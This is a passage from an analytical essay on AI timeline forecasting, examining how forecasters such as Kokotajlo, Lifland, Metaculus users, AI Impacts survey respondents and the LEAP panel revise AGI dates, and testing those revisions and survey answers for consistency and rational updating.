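Outside the laboratory nobody knows how strong each piece of news really is. Augenblick and colleagues used the time left before the outcome as a substitute, since news today usually says little about an event months away. They examined more than 20,000 sporting events on a betting exchange, and prices of options on the S&P 500 share index with 955 expiry dates. In both markets, prices moved too much when the outcome was distant and too little when it was near. For the share index, the excess disappeared about two weeks before expiry. (Option prices also reflect how much investors dislike risk, so they are an imperfect measure of belief.)

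If this carries over to AI, we should expect the same forecasters to err in both directions. Most AI news is weak evidence about the date of AGI, which is still far off by most forecasts, so forecasters would tend to overreact to each new benchmark score and underreact to the rare result that is very informative. Their dates could then move too much from month to month and too little over a decade. This is an extrapolation from coloured clues, football matches and share prices, but it fits people's complaints about AI forecasters better than either error does alone.

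The most direct evidence about Metaculus comes from an analysis of about 1,000 of its yes-or-no questions, prompted by Alexander's remark that forecasts there seemed to have momentum. The analyst found that, on average, a rise in the community's forecast one day was followed by a fall the next, rather than another rise. This reversal was strongest on questions with few forecasts. The questions with the most forecasts may have had slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, judged by eye.

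This result does little to clear Metaculus of Yudkowsky's charge, because daily data are badly suited to testing it. When few people forecast a question, one careless forecast can push the median up one day, and the next forecast pulls it back. This noise creates reversals whether or not the underlying forecast is slow to update. Suppose it is slow, so that one day's change has a correlation of 0.2 with the next. Noise with a standard deviation a bit less than half that of the underlying daily changes would cancel this correlation, and the analyst would find a correlation of zero.

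A daily test can also barely detect slow drift. If a forecast rises by a predictable 15 points over a year, that is 0.04 points a day. Against typical daily changes of about one point, the drift would raise the correlation by around 0.002, which nobody would notice. Yudkowsky was complaining about people who take six years to arrive at a view. The questions in the analysis also covered many subjects, and Metaculus users might respond quickly to election news and slowly to AI news. The analysis is good evidence that nobody could easily make money by betting that yesterday's change on a typical Metaculus question will continue, but it tells us little about whether the community was years late on AI.

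A better test of his charge would use one forecast every six or twelve months for many long-running technology questions with fixed deadlines, including those that have since settled. His own proposal would work too. A site could ask users what its forecast will be in three years, then settle the question using its own forecast at that time. If users' average expectation differed clearly from the current forecast, and the later forecast moved as they expected, that would show the community knew something its forecast didn't reflect. The question would have to ask for the *average* future forecast, since asking whether the forecast will rise or fall would bring back the problem with the 90% bill.

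### A forecaster who learns nothing

Suppose 30% of the events on some list will happen, and a forecaster gives every one of them 30% and never revises. Her revisions are all zero, so they average zero and don't predict one another. While the questions are open, she has no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, which balance. When they settle, her forecasts jump to 100% in 30% of cases and to 0% in the rest, with an average movement of

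$$0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2 = 0.21$$

and 0.21 is also her initial uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7. She passes every test in this section without having read a newspaper.

A forecaster can also pass this test while ignoring relevant evidence. Augenblick and Rabin note that if a person never notices a certain kind of evidence, her forecasts match those of a rational person in a world where that evidence didn't exist. A forecaster who follows benchmark scores carefully but pays no attention to chip supply might therefore show no error in her revisions and still be badly informed about AGI.

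While a question remains open, a series of forecasts can be coherent even if it tracks the wrong quantity. Wilkinson and Ferro consider testing a coherent series of forecasts for one quantity as if it were forecasting an unrelated one. Only the final comparison, with the outcome, would change, so a long series would probably still pass. That comparison isn't possible yet for AGI, so the test can't distinguish a well-behaved series of AGI dates from a well-behaved series about something else.

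## What do the recorded changes in AGI dates show?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have unusually long public records of changing their minds about when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project has reconstructed these records from old posts, Metaculus entries and memory. It defines AGI as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but some of the older dates are for other milestones.

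| When | Kokotajlo's median | Basis or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Inferred from 30% by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Inferred from 40% by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | For a "point of no return", which could come before AGI |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None recorded, but he had joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument, partly Lifland's, about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
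| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with another forecaster |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None recorded |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster METR trend, better coding models |

| When | Lifland's median | Basis or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | For "transformative AI", a related milestone |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
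| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten, probably GPT-4 among other things |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people with earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the group's model, and RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | A new model |
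| January 2026 | Start of 2035 | The new model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster METR trend, better coding models |

Lifland inferred the first two medians listed for Kokotajlo from his probabilities for fixed dates, and they show how misleading medians can be. Between 2018 and early 2020, Kokotajlo raised his probability of human-level AI by 2040 from 30% to 40%, and the inferred median moved 20 years earlier. Later in 2020 the listed date moved another 20 years earlier, but it was now for the point of no return instead of human-level AI, so nobody can say how much of that shift was a change of mind.

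Memory is also an unreliable source. Kokotajlo once wrote that he joined OpenAI in early 2022 with a median of 2029. According to Lifland's summary, he joined in late 2022, when his median fell to 2027. It matters whether he changed his date before or after joining, because a date based on inside knowledge would be more interesting than one based on the news.

Since April 2026 the group has mostly reported dates for narrower milestones. One is the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and to November 2027 in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and then to January 2030. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their date for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027 and gave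 TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The AI Impacts surveys cover a longer period, with a different sample of researchers each time.

| Date of even odds for | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
| All occupations becoming automatable | – | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The dates for HLMI come from Portfolio, and the first two dates for occupations come from Sarma and colleagues. In July 2025, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was May 2027. It moved to April 2027 in August 2025, to October 2027 in October 2025, and to August 2028 in July 2026.

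### Did the evidence or the revision come first?

Most of the revisions with a stated reason followed public evidence. Lifland moved his date in July 2022 because the MATH and MMLU results had surprised him. The surveyed researchers' dates hardly changed between 2016 and the summer of 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and their combined date for HLMI was 12 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

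The April 2026 revisions were similar. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a new version of METR's time horizon, measurements of three new models, and the revenue of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which had passed \$2.5 billion a year by early February. A well-read outsider could have known all of this evidence except what some company researchers were saying in private, and the group says it put little weight on that.

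A forecaster who revises after new evidence can still be useful if they interpret it better than others do. Kokotajlo is the best candidate here. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, he gave a date of around 2030 for AGI, while surveyed researchers still gave 2059 in 2022. GPT-3 had come out in mid-2020, so he may have drawn a much stronger conclusion from it than they did. If AGI arrives around 2030, his forecast will look like real foresight. So far, we know only that the surveyed researchers have since moved their date 17 years closer to his, which is weak evidence that he was right.

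Revisions are easier to judge when the forecaster says which number was wrong. In 2026 a writer at Redwood Research explained a revision by saying that AI systems' time horizon on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check seemed about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, when the writer had expected it to be about 4 times longer. This revision also came after the evidence, but readers can see what the earlier forecast assumed and how far off that assumption was.

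### How far would the dates have moved anyway?

The table compares each change with how much later the date would have moved through the passage of time alone. It assumes a forecaster who hears no news and thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already, so the median date moves one year later with each year that passes. For Metaculus, the table instead uses the community's distribution from July 2025.

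| Forecaster and period | Actual change in the median | Change from time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, January 2025 to January 2026 | 3.5 years later | 1 year later |
| Lifland, April 2025 to January 2026 | 3.5 years later | 0.8 years later |
| Metaculus, July 2025 to July 2026 | 1.3 years later | About 2 years later |
| AI Impacts, 2016 to 2022 | 2 years earlier | 6 years later |
| AI Impacts, 2022 to 2023 | 12 years earlier | 1 year later |
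| AI Impacts, 2023 to December 2024 | 5 years earlier | 1 year later |

Kokotajlo and Lifland delayed their AGI dates in 2025 by much more than the passage of time can explain, so something else had changed their minds. Even a forecaster who took each year without AGI as a sign that the problem was hard, and so delayed the date by two years for every year that passed, would have moved it less than they did.

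The Metaculus result is more surprising, because the community apparently became more optimistic about the speed of progress even though its median date moved more than a year later. By linear interpolation, its July 2025 distribution put about 36% on weakly general AI arriving by late July 2026. If we remove that 36%, since no such AI had arrived, and rescale the rest, the median moves to the first half of 2029. The community's actual median in July 2026 was earlier, at August 2028.

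Some forecasters, however, may think the event has already happened and Metaculus hasn't recognised it yet. Because a late ruling can backdate the event, they would have no reason to remove the 36%, and the calculation would overstate how far time alone should have moved the date.

The early change in the survey forecasts looks bigger when measured in years remaining than in calendar dates. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) describes the wait for HLMI as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because it fell from 45 years to 37. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059. But if researchers thought HLMI was equally likely to arrive in each year, given that it hadn't arrived yet, six years without it should have pushed the date to 2067. In that case, eight years is the right measure of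 how much more optimistic they became.

A small change in probability can also move a distant median by decades. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier and the one for HLMI moved 12 years earlier. Under the same assumption of an equal chance every year, the probability of automating all occupations by 2043 rose from about 10% to 14%, and that of HLMI rose from about 33% to 44%. The rise for HLMI was nearly three times as large in percentage points, although its median date moved only a quarter as far.

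A reversal also interrupted the surveys' move toward earlier dates, though comparing the fresh samples from 2016 and 2022 does not show it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that went back to respondents from 2016. Their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, much more than three uneventful years would explain. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many narrower milestones to come sooner than researchers had expected in 2016. Perhaps they had decided that the milestones were easier than they had thought and less informative about HLMI. Or they may just have given noisy answers to a hard question.

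### When the question or the model changes

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed what its forecasts mean by making all its dates conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, it was unclear whether the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some members had been assuming no slowdown.

A forecaster's AGI date can move earlier without any change of mind if she switches from an unconditional forecast to one that assumes no slowdown. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows it down, and that there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past then. Her unconditional probability is 35%. If she reported that number in April and the conditional one in November, readers would see a rise of 15 points.

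The group also changed how it grades *AI 2027*. It had estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it raised this to between 70% and 90%. By then it had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it means the two estimates are not strictly comparable.

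Kokotajlo's April revision came partly from reinterpreting a benchmark. He had thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he cut this to one year. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he assumed, needing a third of the length saves about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months. That is more than a third of the distance he moved his date. (His actual model lets growth accelerate, so the saving in it would be smaller.)

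By August the group preferred a different method, based on how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI currently doubles their speed, that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

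The result depends heavily on the inputs. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April, and the group calculates from their answers that the excess doubles about every three and a half months. With the staff's figures, the same formula gives roughly January 2027. Kokotajlo reasonably suspects that the staff overestimate, but the choice of whom to believe moves the result by 16 months, about twice as much as his own median moved between April and August.

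This pattern is clearest in Lifland's record, where all his revisions from December 2024 to January 2026 cite the group's own models at least in part. A bug fix or a better formula is a good reason to change a forecast, but it gives the forecaster no new information about the world. The usual tests of rational updating assume that people have already worked out everything their evidence implies, which nobody has done. For example, in a comment under the online version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after checking his numbers more carefully and admitted that his views weren't very stable on reflection.

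### The same people, asked twice

The LEAP expert panel avoids most of these difficulties. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how much AI would have affected society by 2040, and asked them again in April and May 2026. The question was about impact rather than the date of AGI, but it had a fixed deadline, and the institute could compare the same people's answers.

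Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is comparable to agriculture. The means cover people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
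|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An expert could produce a rise of 0.20 by moving 20% of her probability up one level. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17.

The convergence between the experts and the superforecasters does not show which group's first answer was better. The experts' was better if AI in 2040 turns out to be a level 8 technology, but if it turns out to be level 7, the superforecasters' was better and both groups have since moved away from the truth.

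A weaker argument favours the experts. People usually know more when they make their second forecast than when they made their first, and the superforecasters' second answer was almost identical to the one the experts had given nine months earlier. A reader who trusts the superforecasters' updated judgement therefore has some reason to think the experts reached a better estimate sooner. However, the superforecasters could have read the experts' published answers in the meantime, in which case their agreement is very little evidence that the experts were right.

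Individual panelists also changed their forecasts much more than the panel's averages suggest. Over the same nine months of news, about 15% of participants raised their mean forecast by more than a whole level and 11% lowered theirs by as much. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 0.9 levels. For rational forecasters, the average squared revision equals the fall in the variance of their forecasts, just as movement equals the reduction in uncertainty for a single probability. So the standard deviation of a typical panelist's forecast would have had to fall a lot, for example from 1.5 levels to 1.2. That seems like too much to learn about 2040 in nine months. More likely, many people interpreted phrases like "technology of the century" differently the second time. Anyone with the individual answers could check this by comparing how wide each person's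 two forecasts were.

Averaging removes most of that noise, but the 264 panelists don't provide 264 independent tests of how forecasters respond to news, because they all lived through the same nine months. If those months happened to contain unusually good news about AI, perfectly rational panelists would have moved up together.

### Could rational forecasters have produced these records?

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their AGI dates much earlier over several years. In 2025 they moved them later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again. The simplest explanation is that they learned from events. Progress in 2025 was slower than Kokotajlo had expected, and coding systems then improved faster than either had expected.

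They may also have overreacted. In April 2026, after three months of good results, they reversed more than a third of the previous year's delay. The November revision rests mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. But METR would not have been surprised if the pace had risen to only 1.3 times its earlier level. In that case AI's own contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.2 times, which one version of the group's calculation assumes for May, so there would be little new acceleration.

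Parts of the record are also consistent with imitation. In 2021 Lifland discounted early dates because he thought people who already believed them were more likely to be drawn to AI safety. By mid-2024 he was spending a lot of time around such people, and he lists this among his reasons for changing his date. Kokotajlo moved his date to 2028 because of an argument that Lifland had helped develop. Several of Lifland's revisions also followed changes to a forecasting model, so a large part of his record may reflect the model's development more than events in AI.

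All four processes could have operated at once, and a chart of medians can't separate their effects. Analysts can still run the standard tests. Lifland's table contains nine changes, and regressing each change on the one before gives a coefficient of about 0.6, which is just statistically significant at the 5% level. Taken at face value, this result means that he updates too slowly and that his next change can be predicted from his last.

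That result depends heavily on his first two changes, of 10 and 12 years. Without them, the coefficient falls to about 0.3 and is no longer significant. The first change is also measured from a date for a different milestone, and the second covers 18 months in which he may have revised his date several times without recording it.

Fixed-date probabilities make a fairer test, and they come with a useful limit. Suppose a rational forecaster gives an event probability $p$. The chance that her probability ever climbs to some higher value $q$ is at most

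$$\frac{p}{q}$$

because if she climbed to $q$ more often than that, her average future probability would exceed $p$.

In 2021 Lifland gave transformative AI slightly more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He had raised this to about 20% by July 2022, and by mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, which implies about a 50% chance by 2036. If we ignore the switch from transformative AI to AGI, a rational forecaster who started at 10% would reach 50% up to about 20% of the time. Kokotajlo started at 30% for 2040, so even if he were now certain, a rational forecaster could have made the same rise up to 30% of the time.

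The sudden revision of November 2026 also passes the test. In August, Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which implies roughly 18% by the end of 2027. Less than three months later, he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, which has to do research as well as write code, would probably arrive by the end of 2027. If a forecaster is well calibrated, a forecast of 18% has at most a 36% chance of later reaching 50%.

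Large swings in both directions would be more suspicious, but there haven't been enough of them. Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by the end of 2027 was a little over 50% in January 2025, about 20% by the summer of 2026, and between 35% and 65% in November. Even at the top of that range, his total movement (the sum of the squared changes) is about 0.3, far below the threshold of about 2.07 for rejecting rational updating.

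The writer at Redwood Research also reversed direction. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress that year had not been unusually fast. In 2026 the same writer nearly doubled the probability for the end of 2028. A rational forecaster could make an increase that large at most a little over half the time.

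A handful of series like these isn't enough to reject the hypothesis that forecasters update rationally. The published records also come disproportionately from people whose dates moved a long way, because there is little reason to reconstruct the history of someone who still gives the date they gave in 2018. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model, an office and much of their evidence, so their records aren't fully independent.

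## What can be tested before anyone knows when AGI arrives?

Researchers can find some errors in AI timeline forecasts without waiting for AGI or for years of revisions by asking forecasters about the same event in two ways. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong.

The AI Impacts surveys contain two such tests, and the researchers' answers fail both by a wide margin.

### Every task or every occupation

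In 2023 the survey team asked respondents two different questions about human-level AI. One was about HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about full automation of labour, which arrives once machines "could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" in every occupation. For both questions, the team told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

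Since occupations are made of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI, and it could come sooner because some tasks belong to no occupation. But the combined forecast that Grace and colleagues report put full automation later, with a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, compared with 2027 and 2047 for HLMI.

All four surveys have this gap. The table shows how many years after each survey the combined forecast reaches 50%. The 2016 figure for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the latest figures come from Portfolio.

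| Survey | HLMI | All occupations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 122 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 37 | 142 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 24 | 93 | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 18 | 74 | 4.1 |

The gap has narrowed from about 105 years in 2022 to 56. But both waits have become shorter, and the wait for occupations is still about four times as long as the other.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so respondents may have put full automation later because they allowed for wars or other disasters. That can explain only part of the gap. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 35% chance of arriving within 20 years and full automation a 12% chance. Disruption alone would account for that difference only if respondents thought there was about a 65%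 chance, by 2043, of a disruption large enough to prevent automation.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". If so, the later date might be better considered, although newspapers nearly always quote the earlier one.

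Grace and colleagues also suggest two misreadings in the preprint of the 2023 results. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may think full automation requires employers to have adopted the machines. The second misreading is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues describe the full-automation estimate as requiring "economic deployment", which the question explicitly excluded.

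### Naming a year or naming a probability

The second test checks whether forecasts change with the format of the question. Half the respondents named the years by which an event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within each of three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with a settled view should give the same probability distribution in either format.

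Adamczewski lists the median raw answers from 2023, before any curve fitting.

| Event | Asked for the year | Asked for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| All occupations | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The typical researcher gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years when asked for a year, but a 30% chance within 20 years when asked for a probability. After fitting curves to everyone's answers, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which puts the published date at 2047, between the 2040 and 2057 that the formats give separately.

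The same thing happens with questions about retail salespeople, so the vagueness of "every task" isn't the main cause. When asked for the year in which the chance of automating a retail salesperson's job would reach 50%, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. Yet the median answer was only 50% when the question was how likely this would be by 2043.

One possible reason is that the question format influences the answers. Asking for the year of 90% probability presupposes that the event will almost certainly happen eventually, which leaves doubters no easy way to disagree. When asked about the next 10 years, doubters can answer zero, as many did for full automation. Respondents may also infer from the periods offered what the survey team considers plausible.

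These gaps are large compared with the changes that make headlines. The HLMI date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and December 2024. Changing the format of the question moves it by 17 years, and asking about occupations moves it by 56 or more. Many respondents probably had no date in mind before the survey and worked one out from the question.

The question format affects the trend over time less than it affects the dates, because every survey used both formats. Grace and colleagues point out that even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. A reader can reasonably conclude that researchers came to expect faster progress in AI, but still have very little idea which year they expect AGI to arrive.

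### What a contradiction costs

An inconsistent forecaster is certain to score worse than she could have. For example, the median answers for 20 years ahead were 30% for HLMI and 2% for all occupations. If one person gave both answers, changing each to 16% would improve her total Brier score on the two questions in every possible case.

| What is feasible by 2043 | Score with 30% and 2% | Score with 16% and 16% |
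|---|---|---|
| Every task and every occupation | 1.45 | 1.41 |
| Every occupation, but not every task | 1.05 | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.05 |

(There is no row for every task without every occupation, because the definitions seem to rule it out.) The result doesn't depend on what happens in AI, so a scorer could count it against her today.

But the calculation doesn't establish what she should believe. Moving both numbers to 30% or both to 2% would also remove the contradiction, and 30% would be a much better forecast if HLMI arrives in time. Adamczewski deals with this by pooling the answers on tasks and occupations. He also takes the median respondent where earlier analyses took the mean, and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. So the same survey can support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116.

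The survey team assigned questions at random, which rules out the possibility that more sceptical people happened to answer about occupations. But because each person answered only one of the two questions, nobody can tell which respondents would have contradicted themselves. Researchers could find out by asking each person both questions a few weeks apart, then showing them any conflict and asking which answer they want to keep. The answers people keep would be more informative than either of the present dates.

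### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Consistency checks find errors but don't give forecasters a reason to think hard. Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for dates after 2030, tries to give them one by comparing their forecasts with another group's instead of with an outcome that isn't known yet. The organiser splits skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, asks both for a probability, and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median.

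Suppose the penalty is $(r-m)^2$, where $r$ is her report and $m$ is the other group's median. Her best report is her expected value of $m$, by the same algebra as for the Brier score. If she thinks the others are as skilled as she is, have the same evidence and are trying equally hard, her best guess at their answer is also her best guess at the truth.

In 2021, Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock compared forecasters rewarded for predicting their peers' forecasts with forecasters rewarded under an ordinary proper scoring rule, using questions whose answers soon became known. The two groups were about equally accurate. The researchers also used the peer-prediction method to estimate how pandemic policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Waiting can't settle that question, because nobody observes the deaths under a policy that a government didn't choose.

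The first result is encouraging, but questions that resolve soon usually have plenty of evidence that can lead two separate groups to the same answer. On AGI, the easiest thing to converge on is a published forecast. A participant with no view of her own can look up the Metaculus median, guess that the other group has seen it too, and score well.

The method also discourages forecasters from sharing private knowledge. A forecaster at an AI company might have seen unreleased results and believe that a milestone has a 40% chance of arriving by next year. She expects the other group, which hasn't seen the results, to say 20%. She does best by reporting 20%, so her private knowledge never reaches the organiser.

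Rewarding forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts doesn't catch errors that both groups share. If both groups assume that METR's time horizon doubles every seven months when it really doubles every four, both might give a 10% chance to something that deserves 50%. Each person would then predict the other group perfectly and collect the full reward.

AI researchers may not know each other's views well enough for this anyway. In the 2023 survey, 671 people said how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, and only 10% answered "a lot". Yet when respondents gave a probability for HLMI within 20 years, about 15% said 4% or less and another 15% said 75% or more, against a median of 30%. "A lot" is subjective, but many of these people probably thought their views were closer to their colleagues' than they were.

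### Paying for surprisingly common answers

People may also misreport what they believe, for instance because an early date attracts attention or a late one sounds respectable. The Bayesian truth serum, proposed by Drazen Prelec in 2004, tries to make honesty pay. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

$$\ln\frac{\text{share who gave it}}{\text{share people predicted}}$$

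where the predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. Answers that turn out more common than people predicted earn a positive score, even if only a minority gave them. (A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.)

For example, a survey asks researchers whether AGI is more likely than not by 2040. Everyone starts out thinking that either 40% or 10% of researchers privately lean towards yes, and that the two are equally likely. A researcher who leans towards yes treats her own opinion as evidence. It makes the 40% case four times as likely as the 10% case, so she expects 34% of her colleagues to say yes. By the same reasoning, a researcher who leans towards no expects 22% to say yes.

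If the true share of yes answers is 40% and everybody answers honestly, the geometric average of the predictions for yes is 26.2%. Each yes answer therefore scores $\ln(0.40/0.262)$, or 0.42. Each no answer scores −0.20, because the share of no answers is 60%, below the predicted 73%.

The researcher who leans towards yes doesn't know which case is true. Averaging over both, she expects to earn 0.17 by saying yes and lose 0.12 by saying no, so she does best by answering honestly. A researcher who leans towards no also does best by answering honestly, because she expects to earn 0.02 by saying no and lose 0.33 by saying yes.

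This works only if the group is large, the others answer honestly, and everyone starts from the same assumptions about how opinions might be distributed. People must also treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks she alone has seen through the hype doesn't do that, and the field has quite a few such people on both sides.

Even when all of this holds, the serum rewards sincere belief even if it is wrong. Suppose a flawed benchmark result persuades many doubters, so the share saying yes rises to 60%, but the average prediction of that share stays at 26.2% because nobody realises how far the result has spread. A yes now earns 0.83, about twice as much as before, entirely because of the flaw.

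### When a panel votes on the answer

The LEAP panel forecasts whether and when more than half of its own members will agree that AGI exists. It gives an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100, with conditional medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

A panel vote has advantages over asking one philosopher. The voters will have seen the systems by the time they vote, which neither group in reciprocal scoring has. Panelists have a stake in the result, since the vote can make their own forecasts right or wrong, but one biased member has little effect on the result in a panel of several hundred.

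A bias that most panel members share does matter. The forecast mixes the chance of AGI with the chance that the judges get it wrong, as does the question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm AGI. The vote may also lag years behind the event, and the panel must still be running, with enough qualified members, in 2050.

Forecasters also need to agree on what they are forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary compares AGI with a 90th-percentile professional in its main text, but a footnote on the same page compares it with "the top human performance". The second standard is much higher, so a reader who relies on the footnote will think that experts expect more capable AI by 2050 than the main text describes.

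### How 23% of the panel became a 23% chance

An earlier LEAP report shows how easily a forecast of a vote turns into something else. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the report had run together:

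1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice in 2030?
3. What percentage of the panelists will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked the third question, but a footnote described the second, and the main text presented the answers as if LEAP had asked the first.

These questions have different answers even for a perfect reasoner. Let $p$ be her probability of rapid progress, $a$ the share of panelists she expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and $b$ the share she expects if it isn't. LEAP scored the answers by squared error, so her best answer to the third question is the average share:

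$$s = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

A reader who sees only $s$ = 23% can't recover $p$ without knowing what she thinks of the panel.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Her probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The institute corrected the report after titotal and another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, raised the problem. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't correct the answers of people who misread the question. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread it. The published 23% probably mixes answers to all three questions, in unknown proportions.

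The institute had good reasons for asking about the panel. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct question, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that even a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully predict what his peers will say. titotal replies that one number can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from her view of the panel. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the panel chooses "rapid" may trust the panel and be unsure about AI, or may think the panel will answer at random. titotal suggests asking for the scenario's probability directly and adding a question about the vote that can be scored. This seems clearly better, though respondents have to answer one more question.

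The 2026 AGI question avoids the error over shares because panelists give the probability that more than half will agree. They still don't give their own probability that AGI will exist.

Bouchard, in a comment under titotal's post, also objects to the scenarios. The slowest one already has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus's median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. A panelist who expects slower progress than this scenario describes can only choose "slow", and may also infer from the list that rapid progress is normal. Like the fixed periods in the AI Impacts surveys, the options may have shifted the answers. To measure the effect, LEAP would have to give some of its panelists a different set of options.

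### Consistent and wrong

A bad forecast can pass all of these tests. Suppose a forecaster derives all her dates from the assumption that AI will replace researchers, and soon afterwards everyone else, once METR's time horizon reaches a working month. She gives the same curve whether the survey asks for years or probabilities, and her date for all occupations is never later than her date for all tasks. Colleagues who share the assumption predict her answers almost exactly, and if they form a majority of a panel, they may vote that she was right.

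Someone who thinks the horizon must reach ten working years can be just as consistent while forecasting much later dates, and these methods can't be used to tell which of the two forecasters is right. They can only be used to identify inconsistent forecasts, such as 30% for every task and 2% for every occupation. Someone who gives both of those numbers should change at least one of them now.

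## How much does agreement among many forecasters add?

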